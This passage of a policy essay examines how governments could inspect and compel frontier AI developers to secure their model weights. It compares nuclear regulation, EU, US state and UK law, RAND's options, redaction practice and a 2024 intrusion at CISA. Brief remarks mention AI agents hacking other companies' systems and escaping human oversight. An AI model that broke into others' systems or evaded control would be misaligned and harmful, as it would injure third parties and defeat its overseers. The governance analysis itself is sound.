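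Intelligence agencies know about state attacks that have never become public, an advantage that neither institutes nor private auditors can easily match. This knowledge matters most at SL4 and SL5, where assessors must judge what a foreign service could do. The agencies also have experts who could attack a developer's systems the way a foreign service would. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI companies more access to government penetration testing, even without new regulation.

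Their independence is more doubtful. An agency that breaks into foreign computers may prefer not to report a flaw that it uses. The government also buys AI models and may want to learn more about them than an inspection requires. Foreign customers might trust a developer less if American intelligence officers had inspected its servers. Written limits on what the team may copy and keep would help, but outsiders would have trouble checking that it obeyed them.

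### Clearances for people and companies

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may be trusted with classified information up to a certain level. The American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Investigators check the person's finances, criminal record and foreign contacts, among other things. Applicants need a sponsor, such as a federal agency or a company that does classified work. The need-to-know rule applies to cleared people too.

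Companies need a facility clearance to do classified work. Officials check who owns and controls the company, paying special attention to foreign owners, and its senior managers need clearances of their own. The government can withdraw the facility clearance if the company breaks the rules. A developer with a facility clearance has satisfied the government that it can handle government secrets, but it may keep its model weights on different computers, so the clearance is weak evidence that the weights are secure.

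The process could also exclude good auditors. Mitch and colleagues report that many small firms find the rules for handling classified information a serious barrier. Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo between 15 and 20, so either might struggle to run a classified office.

Most reviewers wouldn't need a clearance. The American government can generally classify only information that it owns, controls or commissions, so it normally couldn't classify a private company's list of people with access to its weights. Background checks and a legal duty of secrecy might be enough, as they are for Safeguards Information. Reviewers would need clearances to compare a company's defences with classified intelligence about attackers. Brundage and colleagues expect that audits at AAL-4 may require clearances.

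The main objection to requiring every reviewer to hold a clearance is that the United States normally grants clearances only to its own citizens. A foreigner with a rare and urgently needed skill can sometimes get limited access, but not to Top Secret material. Many AI researchers in American companies and auditing organisations are foreigners, so the requirement would exclude some of the people who know most about the systems. It would also exclude much of the British institute's staff, unless the two governments arranged to share the information.

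Supporters of a strict citizenship rule can point to Grassley and Banks's concern that Beijing pressures Chinese citizens who work on AI abroad. The risk is real, but citizenship is only a rough indicator of it. Aldrich Ames, who sold CIA secrets to Moscow, was an American with a high clearance. Even without a citizenship rule, export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see when nothing is classified, as Brundage and colleagues note.

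A review could divide the work between two groups. Auditors of any nationality who had passed background checks could examine the access lists, settings and logs, subject to export controls. A few specialists with security clearances could then compare the results with classified intelligence and tell the company, for example, that its limit on outgoing data was too high. They couldn't tell the other auditors which foreign operation had led them to that conclusion, so the lead auditor might have to sign a verdict without knowing all the reasons for it.

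## What can regulators compel AI developers to show?

Auditors and safety institutes mostly enter AI companies by invitation and see what the company has agreed to show them. As of December 2026, no regulator has the powers over frontier developers that the NRC has over nuclear plants, where it can send in inspectors, order repairs and shut the plant down if the owner refuses. The European Commission comes closest because it can demand documents, test models and impose large fines. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire outside auditors from 2028. The American federal government relies on promises that companies can break without legal penalty.

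### An inspector the owner can't turn away

Section 50.70 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires every reactor licensee to open its records, premises and activities to the NRC. The licensee must give the inspectors stationed at its plant free office space and immediate access equal to that of regular employees. Staff may not tell one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. METR's six evaluators at Anthropic have broadly similar access, but only because Anthropic agreed to it.

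A nuclear plant owner who refused to admit an NRC inspector could lose the plant's licence. Nobody needs a licence to train or sell an AI model, so an AI regulator has to threaten a different penalty.

| Rules | Do they cover the security of weights? | Who may inspect? | What happens if the company refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC rules for nuclear plants | (Cover plant security in detail) | NRC inspectors, on site | Fines, orders, loss of the licence |
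| EU AI Act | Yes, for the most capable models | The Commission and experts it appoints can test the model | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover; removal of the model from the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for unreleased models | Nobody routinely | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, through the developer's published framework | Nobody routinely | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
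| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Yes, through the developer's published framework | A private auditor that the developer hires | The developer breaks state law |
| White House accord | Not expressly | An outside auditor or evaluator that the company works with | Nothing |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, not yet law | Not expressly | Commentators disagree | Possible sanctions |

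### Europe can ask, test and fine

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model, including its weights, and for its physical infrastructure, but a company and a regulator could disagree about what counts as adequate.

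The general-purpose AI code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to name the attackers their defences should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Those are roughly the attackers that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. An appendix lists security measures, and a company may substitute others that achieve the same objectives. Signing is voluntary. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only this chapter. Companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act.

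The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect in August 2026, and it asked about developers' security practices that month. Article 91 lets it request documents and information. A formal request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The companies still write the answers themselves, as they would have done for Grassley and Banks, but they risk a fine if they mislead the Commission, while ignoring the two senators carries no such risk.

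Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model when the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. This power suits questions about what a model can do. An inspector checking how well the weights are protected would have to request settings and logs on paper and could not watch an administrator produce them.

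The Commission might be able to enter a developer's premises another way. Where a company builds a product such as a chatbot on its own model, Article 75 gives the EU's AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority, which under general EU product law include entering premises. But those powers are for checking the product, and the duty to protect the weights concerns the model, so a developer would probably contest an inspection that used them to investigate how it protects the weights.

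A company that refuses a request, blocks an evaluation or ignores a demand to fix something faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that is up to $600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the developer withdraw it. Losing the European market would hurt the developer, but it could still train and store the model in America, where a thief could copy it. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

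### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every 26 minutes. No official is responsible for visiting developers to check whether these descriptions are true.

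Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied an unreleased model, the developer might have no duty under this part of the law to tell anyone in California. The drafters may have wanted to spare the state reports of minor breaches, but death or injury is the wrong threshold for reporting stolen weights, because by the time a stolen model hurts somebody, the state can do little about the copy.

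New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments it follows the Californian law closely, but it has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, higher fines for repeat violations and a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That department already sends examiners into banks, so New York has relevant experience if it decides to inspect AI developers.

This summer the law firm Akerman observed that neither state had a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. California has since passed two laws about auditors. AB 1405 covers the registration and conduct of people who audit AI systems, and SB 813 covers state recognition of independent organisations that verify those systems. These laws may make good auditors easier to find, but they don't require a developer to hire one.

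Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first American law to mandate outside audits of large AI developers. A frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance annually. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The framework must address cybersecurity. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) notes that the law also sets requirements for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results.

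Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from describing safety processes to demonstrating that they work. That is an advance, but the auditor checks the company against its own framework. Akerman compares the law to federal securities regulation, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. A developer that promises "appropriate" security could pass an audit with practices that would breach a rival's more precise promise to restrict copying. The developer also hires the auditor, which creates conflicts of interest.

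The three laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is based, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out. That includes practically every major developer in the world.

### Washington's voluntary checks

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest AI models to report the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting their model weights. The order claimed this power under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

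Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for the federal government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR Group, says that the order imposes no new mandatory regulation and that Trump had rejected an earlier, broader draft, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump in September to publish the framework. While it stays confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the government asks about the security of model weights.

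On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors who receive everyone's reports. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

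The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, quotes the accord at length in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The companies undertake to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models in "areas like cybersecurity", and to ensure that the models don't hack other systems. Cybersecurity here means what a model might do to others, rather than theft of the model itself. An auditor could confirm that a company fully complies with that passage without checking who can copy the weights, though a company could choose to have that checked too.

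The accord also sets no common standard for measuring compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no shared auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings. Two signatories could hire auditors of very different ability, give them different access and both truthfully report that they had complied. The signatories concede that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

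Congress could compel AI developers to disclose security information before regulators do. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). From January, their committee chairs will be able to subpoena companies that have so far ignored letters or sent redacted replies. A subpoena can obtain documents and testimony about past security, and a committee can hear sensitive evidence in private. But subpoenas are a poor substitute for inspection, since companies can contest them for months and few congressional staff know how to read an access log.

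The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would cover developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. The original text would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which threatened Illinois's audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Lau and colleagues say that Obernolte has not yet accepted the changes. If Trump vetoed a bill, the Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

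In December 2025 Trump created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, argues that the administration cannot override state law without Congress, and Congress has so far not overridden state AI laws.

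### Britain's unfinished bill

The UK AI Security Institute relies on companies' permission to examine their models, and its access also depends on the US government. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing the latest models, and that by 12 October the institute had resumed its tests.

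On that day the government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that it would consider stronger protections through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents.

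Commentators describe the new clause very differently. Smith (2026), in the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says ministers would gain broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and sanction those that don't comply. A developer could come within the bill's scope as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, an article for the broadcaster LBC, describes a power to gather information when an incident results from "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. He adds that when an MP asked the minister for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her.

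Under Miller's reading, a spy who copied a model's weights would not trigger the power, because no agent would have escaped anyone's control. Smith's reading could allow an inspection, but its purpose would be to protect British hospitals and utilities, and a developer could argue that weights stored in California had little to do with them. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. The bill was still not in force at the start of December.

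The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement that lets independent experts check that developers are managing the risks. But 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says only that he has "asked" the companies to be transparent and is offering them the institute's expertise. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, suggested making transparency a condition of operating in Britain. This would be something like a licence, and its force would depend on how much the companies value British customers.

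### How many people would it take?

| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | About 2,800 in early 2025 | About $944 million in fiscal 2025 |
| CAISI | Far fewer than the UK institute | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in fiscal 2024 |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year, with another £120 million promised in October 2026 |
| EU AI Office | More than 125, many of them on other work | Part of a Commission department, with no separately voted budget |

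The new British funding reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* is almost twice the institute's annual budget, although the government may spread it over several years. The NRC is far larger than any of the AI bodies, but besides checking security it licenses reactors, reviews designs and regulates nuclear materials, and plant owners pay most of its costs through fees.

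The NRC spends much less effort on routine security inspection than its size suggests. Before this year's cuts, inspections took 287 hours a year per plant, or about 15,800 hours across 55 plants, roughly the working time of nine people. At the same hours per company, inspecting a dozen frontier developers would take two people. Inspectors of AI companies would need more time to prepare, but even ten times the hours would take only about 20 people, who would still need a legal right to enter the companies' facilities.

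### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues sketched three ways to give somebody that right and a fourth option that relies on cooperation. The ratings are theirs.

| Option | Who takes part | Last resort | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Every developer above a risk threshold | Suspension of training or deployment | High | High | Heavy |
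| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want government customers | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Developers that choose to join | Loss of certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that choose to cooperate | None | Low | Low | Light |

The first option, which Mitch and colleagues call SAFE-AI, resembles the NRC. Congress would turn CAISI into a regulator inside the Commerce Department, with a five-member board that the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Developers would register their models and submit security plans. Inspectors would visit, interview staff and check whether developers follow their plans, and government hackers would attack the riskiest companies' systems. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, even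 if no one was injured.

A company that failed would first get a plan for fixing the faults, with a suggested 30 days for critical failures and 90 for moderate ones. Continued failure would bring fines, starting at $10 million for the worst violations, with perhaps $5 million more for each day of delay. One suggested cap on the total is 2 per cent of annual revenue. A company with revenue of $20 billion would reach that cap of $400 million after 78 days, and might choose to pay it to finish a new model first. The power to halt training is therefore more important than the fines.

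SAFE-AI would sort developers by how much computing they use in training, with the strictest rules above 10^26 operations. This threshold is easy to write into a law but will not stay selective for long. Crowell & Moring cites projections that about 30 models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It could also miss a dangerous model that a company made with less computing through distillation. The regulator would also depend on the developer to report how much computing it used.

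The standards for the top group would aim at roughly SL3 and SL4. One standard, for example, would require companies to prevent sophisticated state attackers from accessing weights. Inspectors would need a fixed attack to measure the defences against, so the regulator would probably have to define one in secret, as the NRC did.

Congress would also have to consider the Fourth Amendment. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. These warrants are easier to get than criminal ones, and the court has allowed inspections without a warrant in closely regulated trades such as selling guns or liquor. AI development is not a closely regulated trade today, so a company could insist on a warrant. The inspector could still get in, but the company would gain time to hide or fix problems.

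The second option would extend FedRAMP to the developers of models that federal agencies use. It needs only procurement rules, not a new law, and the government is a valuable customer. But it is meant to protect the models that agencies rely on, and Mitch and colleagues note that agencies can already use frontier models through approved cloud services without the developers applying the full controls to their internal systems. To help protect weights, the rules would have to cover the developers' research clusters.

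Under the third, an industry body would certify its members after outside audits and list them in a public registry. The researchers doubt it could punish anyone effectively. The industry-run regimes they studied, for electricity grids and payment cards, ultimately relied on powers that governments had authorised. An AI consortium would have to rely on shaming its members, who could leave. The White House accord is weaker still, because it has no common standard, no registry and no certification that a company could lose.

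The fourth consists of help with standards, intelligence about attackers, access to government penetration testers and better vetting of staff. A government could offer all of this now. This help might do more for a willing company than an inspector would, but it can't make an unwilling company improve its security.

Mitch and colleagues did not measure any of these ratings. The "high" rating for SAFE-AI assumes a capable regulator, and their case studies show regimes failing where staff or enforcement were weak. A small agency with a hostile White House and no power to keep its inspectors would not deserve that rating.

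### The case against compulsion, and the reply

The administration worries mainly about speed. Trump postponed signing the June order because he feared that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday. Smith raises a related concern about Britain, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. A country that depends on foreign models may lose more than it gains by pressing their developers.

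This argument is strong against requiring government approval of every model before release, but much weaker against checking who can copy a model's weights. Inspectors can examine access lists and logs while the company carries on working, and need not delay any launch unless they find something serious. America would also lose its edge if weights were stolen.

The industry objects to having many different rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, told a panel on 1 December that "the real question is do you have a harmonized national approach or not". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his warning that inconsistent requirements fall hardest on small businesses. The CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by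 2035, but some $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption it assumes would follow. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, most of which have nothing to do with guarding model weights.

Frontier developers have little reason to complain of a patchwork of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as harmonised enough to form a de facto national standard. The heavier duties in California and Illinois start at $500 million in revenue. Schruers's argument supports a single federal law, which could include inspections. Alan Butler of EPIC told the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

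Compulsion can also make security worse. Mitch and colleagues warn that burdensome rules lead to fatigue and superficial compliance. A fixed rule may also keep requiring outdated defences after attackers have changed their methods, and security staff who are preparing documents for an inspection have less time to look for intruders. A regulator can reduce this problem, though not remove it entirely, by specifying results as well as measures and by accepting evidence that a company already has, such as its FedRAMP assessment.

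Supporters of voluntary checks can also point out that METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it better access than any AI law gives an official. A company that invites reviewers in may tell them more than one that responds through lawyers. But the company chooses what they examine, and so far that has mostly been the behaviour of its models. The companies that volunteer are also those that want to show they have nothing to hide, and the public most needs to know about the others.

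Developers have their own reasons to guard their model weights, but other people would bear much of the harm from a theft, so companies have reason to spend less on security than the public would want. They have even less reason to spend if they suspect competitors of cutting corners. The Pentagon relied on its contractors' claims about their cybersecurity until auditors checked them. AI developers' claims about the security of their weights have not yet been tested in a comparable way.

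## Who decides what stays secret, and who guards the files?

A company may want to keep a security document from the public because the details would help attackers or because they would help competitors. American nuclear law has separate rules for these two reasons, and a government agency makes the final decision under both. The AI laws in California and New York put both reasons into a single clause and let the company apply it. Neither law names an official entitled to read what the company has blacked out.

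### Two reasons, two procedures

Safeguards Information covers details that would help an attacker. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, only an authorised person can put a document in this category, and the first page must show that person's name, title and organisation and the date of the decision. Only the NRC, or someone acting with its approval or in consultation with whoever made the original decision, can lift the protection. That official must also check that a reader couldn't combine the document with other public information to work out something still secret. In general, nobody has to weigh the public's interest in reading a document that meets the definition.

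eCFR's *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding* sets out a different procedure for commercial information. The NRC normally publishes its final records. A company that wants to keep a trade secret out of them must ask when it submits the document, mark the pages and supply a sworn statement in which a senior manager describes the specific harm that publication would cause. The NRC may publish anything the company did not mark.

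The agency then decides whether the information is confidential. It considers whether the owner has kept the information private, whether owners customarily keep such information private for good reason, whether the NRC received it in confidence, and whether it is already available from public sources. If the information meets these tests, the NRC weighs the company's competitive position against the public's right to know the basis for the agency's decision and its effects. It can therefore publish a genuine trade secret if the public's right to know outweighs the company's interest. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, when the NRC gives notice that it may release confidential business information, the company has 30 days to object in writing and state all its grounds. The company can't withdraw the document to prevent its release if the NRC has based a decision on it or somebody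 has requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

When the NRC withholds something from the public on commercial grounds, it can still show the information to contractors, officials from other agencies and the parties to a hearing, as long as they accept a protective agreement or order.

The separation isn't complete, though. Letters and reports about a plant's security that don't qualify as Safeguards Information count as commercial information under the same section of the eCFR, whether or not a competitor could use them. This gives the NRC a legal basis for withholding them, but someone refused on commercial grounds can't tell from that label whether the agency was worried about terrorism or commercial harm.

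### One clause for both reasons

California's SB 53 lets a frontier developer black out parts of the documents it must publish if this is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law (AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same wording. In both states the company must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

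The word "necessary" sets a real limit, but the company decides what is necessary, and nobody weighs the public's interest against the company's. The company doesn't have to swear an affidavit, and it can cite cybersecurity and trade secrets together without saying which reason applies to which passage.

The states can correct a bad redaction only indirectly. An attorney general could sue, arguing that unnecessary redactions make a document noncompliant or that the company's justification for them was materially misleading. The company could defend against the second claim by showing that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A court would decide, and the attorney general could probably demand the full text during the case. But the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect a passage they couldn't read.

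New York's legislature first passed a stronger rule, which would have let the attorney general see a developer's unredacted safety protocol on request, according to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) adds that the state's homeland security division could also have seen the protocol, and that the bill required a yearly independent audit with a redacted public summary. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version has neither the right of access nor the audit. However, the law's new office may write rules for additional reporting, including one requiring developers to send it their frameworks. It could use this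 power to ask for the full text, which would be a sensible first rule.

The EU's AI Act deals with secrecy mainly by restricting officials. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and source code, as well as public and national security. The authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and must delete it when they no longer need it. The article doesn't entitle a company to withhold the information from the Commission. Developers that signed the safety chapter of the code of practice have also agreed to give the AI Office unredacted access to their frameworks. European officials can therefore read more than Californian ones, although Article 78 also gives them grounds for saying little about what they find.

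| Rules | Who decides at first | Who may read the full text | Who can overrule the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards Information | An authorised person, named on the document | People who need to know and have passed the checks | The NRC |
| Commercial information at the NRC | The NRC, at the company's request | The NRC, and others under a protective agreement or order | The NRC |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | No official by right | A court, if the attorney general sues |
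| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | No official by right, unless the new office makes a rule | A court, if the attorney general sues |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, for information it has obtained | The Commission and the experts it appoints | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts |

### When thousands of staff can copy the weights

Suppose an auditor finds that 3,000 of a developer's employees can copy its most valuable weights, although only 40 need to. The developer publishes the audit but blacks out this finding, citing cybersecurity and trade secrets.

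While the 3,000 still have access, the security argument for keeping the finding secret is strong. A spy who read it would learn that almost any employee was worth approaching. Suppose a skilled thief has a one in 1,000 chance of getting what he needs from any one employee, by bribery or by stealing a password, and each attempt is independent. If he tries everyone with access, his chance of at least one success is about 4 per cent with 40 people and 95 per cent with 3,000. The company should keep the finding from the public for now, as with any unfixed weakness, but has no good reason to hide it from its board or a regulator that can make the company close the accounts.

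The commercial argument is weak even at this stage. A rival couldn't use the finding to build a better model, though it could show the finding to the company's customers. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information can be confidential under the federal Freedom of Information Act without proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. It is enough that the company keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A federal agency could therefore probably withhold the audit finding even if no competitor could use it. California's redaction clause is narrower because it protects trade secrets, which must have economic value from being unknown to others. It is hard to see how a lapse in access control has that kind of value to a rival.

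Once the company has cut the list to 40 and the auditor has checked the change, there is little security reason left to keep the flaw secret, unless other developers share it, for example through a cloud supplier's default settings. Investigators might also be searching the logs for copies made while access was open, and an announcement could warn whoever made them. Those reasons should last for months at most.

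Once a security flaw is repaired, the commercial argument for keeping it secret is very weak. The company might lose customers if its carelessness became known, but the fear of losing them is one of a company's main incentives to be careful.

A better clause would require the company to give a separate reason for each redaction and a date when that reason ends. Until the flaw was repaired, the published audit could state that the auditor had made one serious finding, which the company would disclose after the repair. The auditor should confirm the repair, because the company has an interest in declaring it finished too early or in delaying it. The California and New York clauses don't expressly require a company to restore a redacted passage once the reason for removing it no longer applies.

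### An intrusion at the regulator

If officials received the full text, they would have to guard it. In January 2024 an intruder got into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a system that collected reports from sites that held dangerous chemicals. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps the rest of the American government defend its networks, ran the system.

CISA (2024) told the companies in a letter that the files at risk included surveys of which chemicals each site held, assessments of its vulnerabilities, and its security plan. They also included personal details of employees and visitors whom the government had checked for links to terrorism. A criminal with all the files on one site could have learned what was there, where the defences were weak, and what the owner had done about it.

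The intruder got in through a device made by Ivanti that staff used to connect remotely, then installed a webshell (a program for running commands on the device) and used it several times over two days. CISA noticed on 26 January and took the system offline. It found no evidence that the intruder had taken data or moved beyond the device. CISA had encrypted the files and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach.

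The agency's defences seem to have limited the damage, although investigators can miss a theft. Other details are less reassuring. On 19 January, four days before the intrusion began, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect their Ivanti devices against known flaws. CISA acknowledges in its *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* that the number of people and organisations potentially at risk made this a "major incident" under federal law. Its letter to companies is dated 20 June, almost five months after the discovery. CISA had never collected contact details for the people it had vetted, so it had to ask the companies to notify them voluntarily.

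The files went back to June 2007. Congress had let the chemical security programme lapse in July 2023, so the intruder reached a system holding plans that CISA could no longer enforce. A duty to delete old files, like the one in Article 78, would have left fewer to steal.

If an AI regulator collected full security reports from a dozen frontier developers, a spy could get them all by breaking into the regulator instead of each company. But the reports would be easier to protect than CISA's system, because a dozen companies don't need an online portal. They could deliver their reports by hand to an office that kept them on computers with no outside connection, as the NRC does with Safeguards Information. California's law requires its Office of Emergency Services to take "all necessary precautions" to protect the reports it receives on developers' internal use of their models. New York's law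 requires "all reasonable precautions". Neither law specifies locked storage, isolated computers or encryption.

### Reading the files without taking copies

Inspectors could avoid creating a new target by reading the files at the company and leaving them there. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for the most sensitive material. They also want full audit reports to go to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. They suggest AI tools might summarise material too sensitive to share directly. That could help, but the auditor would have to know that the company hadn't tampered with the tool or chosen what it read.

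Leaving every document with the developer makes it harder to hold both the company and the regulator to account. Suppose the regulator fined the developer for letting 3,000 people copy its weights, and the developer went to court. The judge would want to see the access list from the day of the inspection, but the developer would have it. Later reviewers would have a similar problem. The NRC's inspector general, for example, relied partly on inspectors' records to audit the cybersecurity programme. Congress couldn't obtain papers the agency never had, and a lazy or corrupt inspector would leave little trace.

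As a compromise, the inspector could take away a short memo that states the finding, the evidence and the method, but omits names and system details. The company would have to keep the evidence under seal for several years. The inspector could also keep a hash of each file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. If the regulator later needed the access list, it could use the hash to check that the company had produced the same one. A company could still destroy the list and call it an accident, so the penalty for losing sealed evidence would have to be at least as heavy as the penalty for the violation it might prove.

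### A secrecy category for AI

Nuclear plants have a legal category for sensitive security information, called Safeguards Information, and chemical sites had a similar one, called Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information, but AI developers have no equivalent. California and New York exempt developers' incident reports and internal risk assessments from their public records laws. A 2002 federal law protects information that companies volunteer about critical infrastructure, but it would be a poor basis for regulation because it also restricts the government's use of that information against those companies in civil cases.

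Arnold (2025) proposes something much broader in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. Jason Ross Arnold is a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy, but he argues that transparency can't stop foreign spies and that commercial companies can't defend themselves against them alone. For models of intermediate risk, he would combine compulsory safety disclosures with state-enforced secrecy for weights, new algorithms and architectures. For the riskiest models, a new classification system would treat the models and the methods for building them as state secrets, and staff would need security clearances.

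Nuclear weapons law already has a category that broad. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody works it out, even from public sources. In 1979 a court temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had put together from interviews and public material. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information will remain the right tool if ordinary people can use AI models that could reconstruct such secrets.

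They are writing about what models might reveal, but their doubt also applies to Arnold's idea of making AI methods secret, since researchers elsewhere may discover the same methods independently. But nobody can work out from first principles who is able to copy a company's weights. A narrow secrecy category for the details of weight security is therefore more likely to work than a broad one for AI research.

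Even a narrow category of protected information can grow. After September 2001, the NRC used orders to extend Safeguards Information to more licensees and more kinds of document. In 2005 it proposed amending the Code of Federal Regulations to add more items, including information about weaknesses that licensees had already corrected. The present rule is milder and allows the NRC to release information about those weaknesses after an assessment. The 2005 proposal had one feature worth copying, lighter handling rules for material whose disclosure would do less harm.

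An AI category might grow faster, because "security" at an AI company can also mean what its models do to other people's computers. A developer whose agents had broken into another company could try to label the whole account of the break-in as protected. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information forbade officials to classify anything to conceal a violation of the law or prevent embarrassment. Congress could put the same ban into an AI statute and also keep the protection from covering verdicts, penalties or the existence of a serious finding. The regulator should decide disputes over the label, and the protection should expire unless somebody renews it.

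### Employees who report a weakness

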